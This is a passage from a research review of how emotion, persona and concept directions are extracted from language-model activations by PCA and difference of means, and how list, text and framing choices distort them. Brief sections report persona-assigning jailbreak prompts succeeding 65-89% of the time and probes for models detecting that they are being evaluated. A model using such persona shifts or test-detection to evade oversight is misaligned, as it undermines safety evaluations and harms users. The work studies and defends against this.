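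This baseline is high for short lists. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model, impossible coding tasks and then pressed it in eight tones, such as calm, urgent or threatening. Usman's map has seven points, each showing the difference between one of the other tones and calm. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) mapped six emotions in three models that process both text and images.

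| Map | Number of items | Share per component if items were unrelated | Observed share of PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 6 | 20% | 30% to 46% | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Usman | 7 | 16.7% | 59.5% | 3.6 |
| Hollowell | 171 | 0.6% | 26.7% | 45 |

Hollowell's PC1 explains the smallest share of variance of the three but exceeds its baseline by far the most. In the six-emotion maps, PC1 and PC2 together explain 55% to 75% of the variance, but they would be expected to explain 40% even if the six vectors were unrelated.

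A short list also makes it easier for a component to match a label. Usman found that PC1 had a cosine of 0.951 with a direction from the positive tones to the negative ones. Both directions lie in the same six dimensions, where even unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.4. Usman also assigned the positive and negative labels by hand after the fact, and calls the map exploratory.

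PCA gives every item the same weight, so adding synonyms to a list can create an axis. Suppose ten emotions have perpendicular vectors of equal length. Each of the nine principal components then explains 11% of the variance. If a researcher adds nine synonyms for one emotion, all with the same vector as that emotion, PC1 will separate it from the other nine and explain 40% of the variance, even though the model represents each emotion exactly as before.

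Real lists contain many near-synonyms. In Gemma 2 27B, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened". Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, with 29 in fear and overwhelm, 32 in low mood, and only 8 in compassion and warmth. Items also get equal weight no matter how common they are, so "infatuated" counts as much as "happy", and in the persona maps of Lu and colleagues a leviathan counts as much as a teacher.

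### Valence, arousal and the list of emotions

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and their arousal (how activated or calm the person is). In Gemma, PC1 runs from "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" to "terrified" and "hysterical", and PC2 from "playful" and "outraged" to "nostalgic" and "serene". To check whether PC1 and PC2 correspond to valence and arousal, Hollowell used human ratings from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done. These ratings cover 45 of the 171 emotions.

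| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by PC1 | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance explained by PC2 | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of PC1 with rated valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of PC2 with rated arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 ratings, the 95% intervals for Gemma's two correlations are 0.54 to 0.85 and 0.48 to 0.80, so both include Claude's figure. The two models match closely, but both studies used the same list of emotions, and the same model wrote both sets of stories.

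Hollowell had fitted PCA to all 171 emotions and used the 45 rated ones only for the comparison. When Hollowell refitted PCA on those 45 alone, arousal no longer lay on PC2. With random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal did not lie on PC2 in about two-thirds of the subsets, and its median correlation with PC2 fell to 0.43. This explained an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who had studied 27 emotions in three other models and found that no single component captured arousal. When Hollowell used the ratings to find the combination of several components that best matched arousal, the correlation was 0.89 in Gemma, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues had reported. The activations contain information about arousal in both studies, but the length of the list affects whether PCA puts arousal on its own axis.

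In a second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), refitting PCA on the 45 rated emotions moved arousal from PC2 to PC3 in all six Gemma 2 models tested. The models had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Arousal's correlation with PC3 was still between 0.67 and 0.77 in absolute value. PC2 and PC3 had nearly equal variances in these fits, so a small change in the data could swap them. When Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions 1,000 times, arousal was on PC2 in 25% to 36% of the samples, depending on the model.

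Longer lists of emotions gave mixed results. When Hollowell fitted PCA to the 161 emotions in one large lexicon of ratings, arousal returned to PC2 in five of the six models, but with the 126 emotions in another, it did so in only two. Whether arousal is the second axis therefore depends on both the model and the list. It is much safer to claim that these models have a direction that tracks arousal.

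The correlations also depend on the layer. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, PC1's correlation with valence rises from about 0.5 in the early layers to about 0.75 at layer 34. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so Hollowell applied one sign convention to all the layers, but PC2's correlation with arousal still changes sign. It is −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stays positive only from layer 27 onwards. Before layer 27, PC1 or PC3 always correlates with arousal more strongly than PC2 does, so PC2 mostly reflects something else in those layers. Hollowell had required each axis to hold across list sizes and layers, and so counts valence as replicated but not arousal.

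Another feature of the map comes from the list alone. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions lie on the negative side of PC1, which might suggest that the model has a gloomy view of emotion. Hollowell tested this with valence ratings for 161 of the words. On the ratings alone, 101 of them should fall on the negative side, and only 88 do, so the list is more lopsided than the map. (Hollowell also found that the gaps between actual and predicted positions had a median close to zero. That is weaker evidence, because a regression makes the gaps average zero whatever the model does.)

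The 78 positive emotions lie on average 93/78, or about 1.2, times as far from the centre as the 93 emotions on the other side. This follows from subtracting the mean, which makes the coordinates on the two sides balance.

Hollowell reports that positive emotions tend to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.41 between length and position on the valence axis, and interprets length as the scale of the representation. The same arithmetic may explain part of this finding, because each vector starts at the grand mean, which lies closer to whichever kind of emotion is more common on the list. Adding more positive words would move the mean towards them and shorten their vectors.

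### The stories behind the averages

A map of emotions also depends on the words in the stories. To measure how much, Hollowell built a version of the map without running the model, using only its embeddings, the fixed vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the same stories and followed the rest of the procedure. In this version, PC1 had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. PC2's correlation with arousal was only 0.18, compared with 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers contribute much more to the arousal axis than to the valence axis.

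Embeddings are part of the model, so this version of the map still reflects something the model has learned. In the study of six models, Hollowell divided the 100 topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half with the same emotion in the other. Matching by word counts, which don't depend on anything a model has learned, gave the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time, roughly as often as matching by the activations of two different models. The stories about each emotion evidently have a distinctive vocabulary, which any reasonably good model of language will pick up.

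Hollowell also checked whether the vectors work on text from other sources. Over 831,703 tokens, emotions with similar vectors had similar scores, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity. Two vectors that point the same way will score any text alike, whether or not it has to do with emotion, so this result gives less support than it appears to. The tokens with the highest scores are more informative. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the top token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Among the highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but that word had the highest score in only 9 of them. The surrounding passages usually fitted the emotion, so the vectors are better for finding emotional passages than for locating the emotion within them.

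*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the stories directly. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers then recorded both models' activations on both sets of stories. This separates the effect of which model wrote the stories from the effect of which model read them.

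| Model reading the stories | Apertus stories: highest correlation of PC2 with arousal | Gemma stories: highest correlation of PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Changing the writer made a large difference, while changing the reader made hardly any. Even the low correlations may be too high, because each is the best result from 31 or 40 layers. With about 170 words, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a best value of 0.17 or 0.21 is not far from what chance would produce. Valence was much less sensitive, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations.

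Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the Gemma stories contain more cues about arousal, and leave testing this to future work. Hollowell's refits suggest that with the Apertus stories, arousal might have moved to PC3 instead of disappearing. Van der Ben and colleagues would not have seen this because they compared arousal only with PC2.

Something similar may have happened to valence in Gemma-4-E4B. With the Apertus stories, PC1's correlation with valence peaked in an early layer and fell almost to zero by layer 18. But the arrangement of the 171 vectors changed only gradually from layer to layer, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information about valence was still there.

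Xing and colleagues compared a wider range of material: three sets of stories by different language models, two collections of photographs of faces, and two sets of synthetic images. Each source covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They compared the arrangements of the six emotion vectors using linear CKA, a score that equals 1 when two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. The median score was 0.99 for different models given the same source. For one model given different sources, the median was 0.90 and the lowest score was 0.69.

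The differences affected which emotions lay close together. With the face collection RAF-DB, disgust was close to happiness and fear was close to anger in all three models. With AffectNet, the other collection, disgust was closer to anger and fear to surprise. A researcher who used only RAF-DB might have concluded that these models confuse disgust with happiness, when the pattern came from the photographs.

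As in the other studies, PC1 matched human valence ratings more consistently than PC2 matched arousal. With only six emotions, a single correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the consistency across sources and models is more informative than any one correlation.

### Comparing models on the same list

If models read the same texts about the same items, neither the list nor the texts can explain a difference between their maps. The Hollowell study used this design with six models. PC1's share of the variance fell from 31.6% in the smallest base model to 29.8% in the middle one and 26.7% in the largest, and the versions trained to follow instructions showed almost the same decline. Hollowell had predicted an increase. PC1's correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, and a simple classifier could tell the emotions apart about equally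 well at every size. The larger models therefore spread the differences between emotions over more directions without making the emotions less distinct. Size may not be the cause of the decline, though, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch.

Even with a fixed list of items, the choice of layer can affect the result. The correlation between PC2 and arousal also seemed to rise with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest base model to 0.67 in the largest. Hollowell had planned to use the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, which for the smallest is layer 17.33, rounded to 17. At layer 18 of that model, the correlation was 0.66, and almost all of the apparent effect of size disappeared.

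*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotions in twelve models from six families. In five of the families, the similarities between pairs of emotions followed much the same pattern, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Jeong considers the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, unreliable for this comparison because its activations almost all point in the same direction. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had opposite profiles on Jeong's tests of how readily they give way to a user and how well they follow procedures, but their emotion maps had a correlation of 0.81, so the maps don't show what makes these two models behave differently.

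This close agreement across five families depends on using the same procedure for every model. In a separate analysis, Jeong had two models write emotional text and varied eight settings, including the number of prompts, the layer and the token position. Maps of the same model made with different settings had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.03. Two studies that use different settings can therefore disagree almost completely about the same model.

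Individual emotion vectors can still be useful when the map is questionable. When Xing and colleagues added an emotion's vector to a model's activations as it processed a photograph of a face, the model became much more likely to name that emotion. On average, the emotion it named changed for 47% of the photographs, while the gender it named changed for only 2%. Vectors computed from stories worked about as well as vectors computed from images. But these experiments steer with the vector for a single emotion, so they don't show that the model uses PC1 or PC2. The main persona study did steer along the axis itself.

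### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues made their persona maps in much the same way, but with roles instead of emotions and without the neutral dialogues. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's map needed the most components, 19, to explain 70% of the variance. If the roles were unrelated, 19 components would explain only about 5%, so the low dimensionality isn't a result of having too few roles on the list.

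The list of roles is probably part of the reason the same components held so little of the variance in ordinary chat replies. It includes ghosts, swarms and leviathans, which few users ask for. An axis that separates these from reviewers and consultants can account for much of the variance among the role averages but little of the variance in ordinary chats.

Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 as the distance from the Assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays by default. The way they built the table may have strengthened this axis. A judge model separated replies in which the model fully became the role from replies in which it took on some of the role but still called itself an AI. A role with at least ten replies of each kind got two rows, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". In Qwen, which had the most rows, 275 roles became 463 rows, so at least 188 roles must have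 had two. The two rows for a role differ by definition in whether the model still presents itself as an AI, and this difference adds variance along PC1.

The most direct of their checks on this concern was to repeat the analysis with 240 character traits. Each row was the average activation over replies when the model was told to show a trait, minus the average when it was told to avoid it, so there were no pairs of "fully" and "somewhat". PC1 again ran from traits that suit an assistant, such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", to traits such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". The axis therefore doesn't depend on one list, although Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write both lists.

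They also projected the model's default replies onto the components of the role map. On a scale where the most extreme roles lie at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of PC1 and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. The default replies were not used to compute the components, so this is a fair test of the interpretation.

Agreement between the three models is harder to interpret. The roles' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models, but all three models were given the same list of roles, which could have produced the agreement. PC2 was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but different in Gemma (below 0.61), and PC3 differed even between Qwen and Llama (0.56). Since the list was the same, these differences must come from the models or from the replies they wrote.

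Lu and colleagues also suggest that the persona axes already exist before a model is trained as an assistant. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. But the base model was given replies written by the chat version. Bards and consultants use different words, so two models could arrange the same replies similarly because of the vocabulary in them, just as word counts were enough to match emotions between two sets of stories. A persona map built from embeddings would show how much of the agreement vocabulary explains.

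The strongest evidence that the axis affects the model's behaviour comes from steering. Lu and colleagues steered with a difference of means, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average activation of the default replies minus the mean of the averages for fully played roles. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, began to claim a human birthplace and years of professional experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models much less likely to comply with 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

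Constant steering can also damage ordinary replies, so Lu and colleagues tried a milder intervention in Qwen and Llama. They changed an activation only when its projection onto the axis fell below a typical value, and then raised the projection to that value. This reduced harmful replies by almost 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

The axis also reflected differences between conversations unrelated to the list of roles. The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. In another test, the model first answered an unrelated question in some role and then received a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis doesn't measure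 harmfulness itself, because "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two roles lay at similar distances from the Assistant.

At the middle layer of each model, the Assistant Axis had a cosine of more than 0.71 with PC1, so the angle between them was less than about 45 degrees. PC1 worked about as well in Lu and colleagues' interventions, but they recommend the difference of means for other models because PC1 may not correspond to the Assistant there. The difference of means is also less sensitive to the list. Adding one role to a list of 400 moves the mean of the roles by only about 1/400 of the distance to the new role, whereas PC1 can switch to another direction when two components have similar variances. But the axis still depends on the list, because it runs from the average role to the Assistant. If the list had contained only professions, the axis would have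 run from the average professional to the Assistant and would not have reflected the contrast with bards and ghosts.

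## How does the choice of contrast set decide the direction?

Any direction computed from a contrast set depends on what is in the set, just as the Assistant Axis depends on the list of roles. Many sets consist of matched pairs, such as polite and rude versions of the same request. Researchers have several formulas for turning the pairs into a direction, which look alike but can give unrelated directions for the same pairs.

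### Centred and uncentred PCA of differences

For each pair, let d be the activation of the positive version minus that of the negative one. Let m be the mean of these differences over all pairs, and S their covariance. The average of ddᵀ is then

S + mmᵀ

The vector m is the difference of means, so in a well-made set it represents the concept. S describes only how the differences vary from pair to pair. PCA without centring finds the eigenvectors of S + mmᵀ. Ordinary PCA subtracts m first, so it finds the eigenvectors of S alone. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, S would be zero and ordinary PCA would find no direction, even though the contrast was perfect.

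Suppose m points along a politeness direction and the differences have a variance of 1 along it. The polite version is sometimes much longer than the rude one and sometimes much shorter, which adds a variance of 9 along a perpendicular direction but doesn't change m. The table shows which direction each formula returns when m has length 4 and when it has length 2.

| Formula | What it uses | m is 4 units long | m is 2 units long |
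|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | m | politeness | politeness |
| Uncentred PCA of differences | S + mmᵀ | politeness (17 against 9) | text length (9 against 5) |
| PCA after centring each pair on its midpoint | (S + mmᵀ)/4 | politeness | text length |
| Centred PCA of differences | S | text length (9 against 1) | text length (9 against 1) |

In the third row, the researcher subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, which leaves d/2 and −d/2. These sum to zero, so the overall mean is already zero and PCA's centring removes nothing. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) call this method "Center PCA" in their steering library EasySteer, which also includes a "Diff PCA" that works on the differences directly. The names are misleading, because Center PCA always keeps m, while Diff PCA loses it if the software centres the differences. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering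 of Data*, describe centring as a critical step that people often ignore.

In Vicidomini's pairs of true and false statements, m was about 2t_G and S was about 4t_P t_Pᵀ. Centring the differences would therefore have removed the general truth direction, t_G, instead of ranking it below t_P.

A blog post from July 2026, *Two bugs in repeng*, describes an extreme case in repeng, another steering library. To find a direction for a single concept, the author paired one fixed positive prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with negative prompts about a list of other words. Because the positive activation was the same in every pair, the differences varied only with the negatives, and S was exactly the covariance of the negatives. At every layer, the direction that repeng returned had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with PC1 of the negatives alone, so it had nothing to do with oceans. It was also unstable,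 since directions from two halves of the data had a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the difference of means. The author reported the fault as repeng issue 77 and limited the claim to sets with a constant positive prompt.

The author also found that repeng used a fast, randomised version of PCA without fixing the random seed. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between the directions from two runs on identical data was as low as 0.52.

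Centred PCA can still find a concept whose strength varies. If some of the polite requests are effusive and others barely civil, the differences vary along m, so S contains the concept. This may be why centred PCA did fairly well in one of the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues. It separated correct programs from copies with a single deliberate fault 81.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the difference of means. Across all their experiments, the difference of means did better on both benchmarks. For every other design choice, the better option depended on the benchmark.

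Other comparisons mostly agree. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean of the differences is the optimal vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones, and reports that it beat PCA and classifiers on most tasks. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts in three models and found that the choice of formula changed AUROC by 0.15, while how a passage's tokens were combined changed it by only 0.016. But when Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthful answers, PCA raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the difference of means raised it only to 56.8%.

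### Distractors in unlabelled pairs

Some researchers have tried to find a truth direction without labeling which answers are right. They give the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". One method is to run PCA on the differences between the activations for the two versions. Another is contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues. As Anthropic describes it on its alignment blog, CCS trains a probe to give the two versions opposite scores (consistency) and to avoid scores near the middle (confidence).

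*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that properties other than truth also meet these conditions. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a bird, a probe can give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the question has that property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two scores always add up to one and are never near 0.5, so the probe satisfies CCS perfectly without any information about truth. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent. In one, a random word, "banana" or "shed", was added to each text, and the resulting classifier predicted the word instead of the right answer.

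This result puzzled some readers because both versions of a question contain the same random word, which should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. A coauthor replied that a model also represents combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "the answer is yes" and "the word is banana" is true (the exclusive or, XOR). A researcher who thought this absurd ran experiments to refute it, but found that the models did represent such combinations along linear directions.

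To see how this affects the differences, let b be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed", and let t be +1 if "yes" is the right answer and −1 if "no" is. The "yes" activation minus the "no" activation is then approximately

2(u + b w + t c)

where u represents the answer word itself, w its combination with the random word, and c whether the answer is correct. If b and t are balanced and unrelated, m is 2u and S is 4(wwᵀ + ccᵀ). Centring is the right choice here, unlike in a steering set, because m reflects only the difference between "yes" and "no", while truth lies in S. But so does the distractor, and PC1 will be w whenever w is longer than c. The polarity-dependent direction t_P is a combination of the same kind, with negation in place of the random word.

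The proof alone doesn't show that a linear probe will find a distractor, since the activations must also contain a suitable direction. The XOR experiments showed that they can contain one. Random words are an artificial distractor, however, and a co-author noted that a distractor has to be clean for PCA to pick it up over other sources of variance. The paper therefore shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they would fail on ordinary text. In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues gave a 70% probability that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful.

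*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested less artificial distractors. On LIAR, a dataset of political claims, prompts asked whether each claim was factually correct, but the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a set of online comments, prompts asked about sexual explicitness, and all methods but one tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The methods included probes trained with labels on an easier task, so labels do not remove the problem if they come from different data.

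### Thirty-six framings of being evaluated

The prompts on each side of the contrast can also be written in different ways without changing their labels. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute a direction from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. They then measure how well the direction separates other prompts and compare scores across model sizes.

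Noël wrote six evaluation framings, such as a trial watched by human supervisors, and six deployment framings, such as a private everyday chat. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing around the same task text gave 36 contrast sets, and each set produced one difference of means per layer. The 400 test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, labelled "testing", and real user requests, labelled "deployment".

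The score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across layers, so a direction that ranked the prompts in reverse also counted as a success. The table shows scores for three of the 36 contrast sets in four Qwen2.5 models. All three sets use the supervised trial as the evaluation framing and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
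|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service for an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of evaluations, while one using the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 sets, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Noël points out that this range includes the correlations reported by two published studies, which had opposite signs.

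However, correlations over four models are weak evidence. They must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the scores were random noise, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, so noise would produce a range this wide, and almost any published correlation would fall inside it. The −0.82 in the table comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly identical scores.

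Noël tested whether noise was the explanation by splitting the test prompts in half and computing the 36 slopes separately on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples, so the slopes are reproducible for these four models. Other models of the same sizes might still have different slopes, because each model could respond to each framing in its own stable way. The correlations also ranged from negative to positive in two other model families, from −0.62 to +0.999 over six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 over four sizes of OLMo-2.

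The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a direction with a cosine of 0.99. In the earlier algebra, the task text is the same on both sides and cancels, so S is tiny and a few examples determine m almost exactly. But m contains every difference between the two framings, including their wording and tone, so its stability across tasks is not evidence that it represents evaluation.

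Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all 36 share, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These shares imply that two directions with neither framing in common have a cosine of about 0.27. Averaging over six framings of each kind would reduce the framing-specific variance to a sixth, so the shared part would make up about 70% of the remaining variance. The shared part is a better candidate for the concept, though it could still reflect vocabulary that most evaluation framings have in common.

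### Why more framings help and more test prompts don't

Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. To work out what this means for comparisons, Noël used generalizability theory, a method that psychologists developed for measurements that depend on choices such as the examiner or the test questions. Its main quantity, the generalizability coefficient, estimates how reliably a study would rank the models if someone repeated it with new framings and new test prompts. A value of 1 means perfectly reliable, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. For k framings and n blocks of test prompts, it is

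M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between the models' long-run average scores. F measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, I does the same for the test prompts, and R is the remainder. (Here, each of the k "framings" is a pair, one for evaluation and one for deployment.)

With one framing and one block of prompts, the coefficient was 0.018. Noël's figures imply that if M is 1, F is about 46 and I about 3.4. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce F, so with a single framing the coefficient can't exceed 1/(1 + 46) = 0.021. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of prompts, F disappears and the coefficient rises to 1/(1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54. The framings matter so much because they change the order of the models. If a framing raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

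Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough to reach a coefficient of 0.80 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Analysing the evaluation and deployment framings separately would require 56 evaluation framings. These estimates are rough because they rest on four models from one family. In the other two families, the model accounted for 3% and 13% of the variance, and the highest coefficient was 0.26. The estimates therefore don't apply to those families, but in all three families the interaction between model and framing was larger than the difference between models.

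Technical choices that papers rarely describe had an even larger effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as which tokens to average over and which layers to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance. At one point, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

### Directions without content

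The score is a direction's largest distance from chance, above or below, across 24 to 36 layers, so even a random vector will score above zero. A score above zero is therefore not enough to show that the direction captures any awareness of evaluation.

Noël measured how high a content-free direction scores. For each pair in a published contrast set of 204 questions, a coin flip decided whether to keep the difference d or replace it with −d, and the direction was the average of the results. This keeps the model, the prompts and the formula but removes m, apart from chance. Such directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free average was 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt formats in the released code was used. One of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above its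 content-free average with one format, and two different models did with the other.

These directions score so well because the two kinds of test prompt are very different. A random direction in a space of many dimensions captures, on average, the same small fraction of the squared distance between two class means as of the total variance. How well it separates the classes therefore depends on the ratio of that squared distance to the total variance. When the classes differ in many ways at once, the ratio is large enough for most directions to separate them a little. Noël calculated an expected AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer and observed 0.599. Choosing the best of many layers raises the score further.

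The test prompts were so different that a classifier using only word counts told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" marked the multiple-choice questions, and words such as "write" and "message" marked the user requests. A high score on this test set is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, but a small margin over the control doesn't show that models lack it. One of the published scaling results also changed little under the only correction Noël could apply. Across 15 models, the correlation with model size fell from +0.60 to +0.56 after Noël subtracted the advantage of choosing the best layer.

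### When class and dataset coincide

Each class in the test set of Noël's study came from a different source, which is a common flaw. If a contrast set has this flaw, adding examples from the same sources cannot separate the concept from the other differences between the sources.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) computes a direction from questions that require reasoning and questions that require memory. The reasoning class included two collections of school maths problems, GSM8K and its multilingual version MGSM. The memory class included PopQA, which asks for facts, and Chinese exam questions in the humanities. In PCA plots of four models, the two classes formed separate groups. The direction between them could represent reasoning, but it could also represent maths or the presence of numbers in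 the question.

Hong and colleagues had a partial answer, because both classes also drew on a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needed and split the questions at a score of 0.5. They also plotted each subject separately, and found that questions rated as reasoning fell in the same region even when they came from subjects as different as physics and history. Because this check holds the dataset and the subject fixed, it is stronger evidence than the plot of all the datasets together.

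It doesn't settle the matter, because the physics questions that need reasoning may also be the ones with numbers to calculate. A comparison with word counts, like Noël's, would show how much of the separation this explains. Hong and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B between GPT-4o's ratings and the questions' positions along the direction. This correlation combines all the subjects, so differences between subjects could explain part of it, as in Robinson's correlations between states. Hong and colleagues improved accuracy on both kinds of question by steering along the direction, after tuning the strength and choosing the sign for each kind. The direction therefore affects something useful, but steering along a direction for mathematical text might also improve accuracy.

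Agarwal's results for 17 concepts suggest that a probe can score higher when its positive and negative examples come from different sources. For seven concepts, such as hedging and causation, the negative examples were the positive passages rewritten without the relevant wording. For the other ten, such as academic tone and bureaucratic language, the negative examples came from different sources than the positive ones. All six concepts with an AUROC above 0.90 are in the second group, and all five with an AUROC near chance are in the first. The probes for the second group may have partly recognised the source. Concepts like academic tone may also be easier to detect, since they affect every sentence of a passage.

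Matched pairs avoid this problem but can be too narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues made pairs of programs that differed only in one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, directions from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time. When used to pick the correct program out of four independent attempts at a task, the same directions succeeded 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Directions from less closely matched pairs, in which the faulty program was a model's own failed attempt, succeeded 56.7% of the time. Part of this gap arose because the best layer for separating the matched pairs was not the best layer for the task. When the best task layer was used for each kind of pair, the gap was still about 25 percentage points. On the simpler HumanEval benchmark, directions from the matched pairs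 did only slightly worse (47.6% against 52.8%).

Removing incidental differences from a contrast set doesn't guarantee a more general direction. Telling a program from a damaged copy of itself may require different information than judging an unfamiliar program does, so the contrast set has to resemble the inputs on which researchers will use the direction.

### Directions that hold across templates

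Directions don't always change with the wording. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For many concepts, such as "knife" and "gasoline", they generated instructions mentioning the concept and took PC1 of the resulting activations as its direction. They repeated this with different templates, such as "pick up the knife and ..." and "move the knife to ...". Directions for the same concept from different templates were much more similar than directions for different concepts from the same template.

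The choice of template also made little difference when the directions were used to reduce unsafe behaviour. Wen and colleagues weakened the directions for dangerous concepts whenever their combined activity was high. The robot carried out 8.1% of unsafe instructions with directions from one family of templates and 8.7% with directions from another. Without this intervention, the rate was above 70% for each of the models they tested on such instructions. When they weakened one concept at a time, unsafe behaviour involving that concept fell by 57 percentage points on average, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by only 1.4 points.

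These behavioural tests are more convincing than the paper's proof that PCA recovers the concepts. The proof averages hhᵀ over the activations h without subtracting the mean activation, which PCA normally does. If the software subtracts the mean, this removes what all the "knife" sentences have in common, and PC1 reflects how they differ from each other.

The results probably differ from Noël's because the concepts differ. Every template for "knife" contains the word "knife", so the directions could agree because of that one word. No single word has to appear in every description of an evaluation, and each framing brings in other ideas, such as supervisors or benchmarks. Truth probes fall in between, since different wordings of a question gave similar directions but bare statements gave a different one. The source of the sentences mattered somewhat even for physical objects. Directions from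 one robot benchmark reduced unsafe behaviour on another from 73% to 28%, while directions from the second benchmark itself reduced it to 11%.

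## When is it right to split the inputs, and when does splitting mislead?

Wen and colleagues computed a separate direction for each template, while Srivastav pooled English and Chinese sentences to find the axis between the languages. Each choice suited its question. Pooling inputs shows what distinguishes them across the whole collection, whereas splitting them by a property shows what still varies when that property is fixed.

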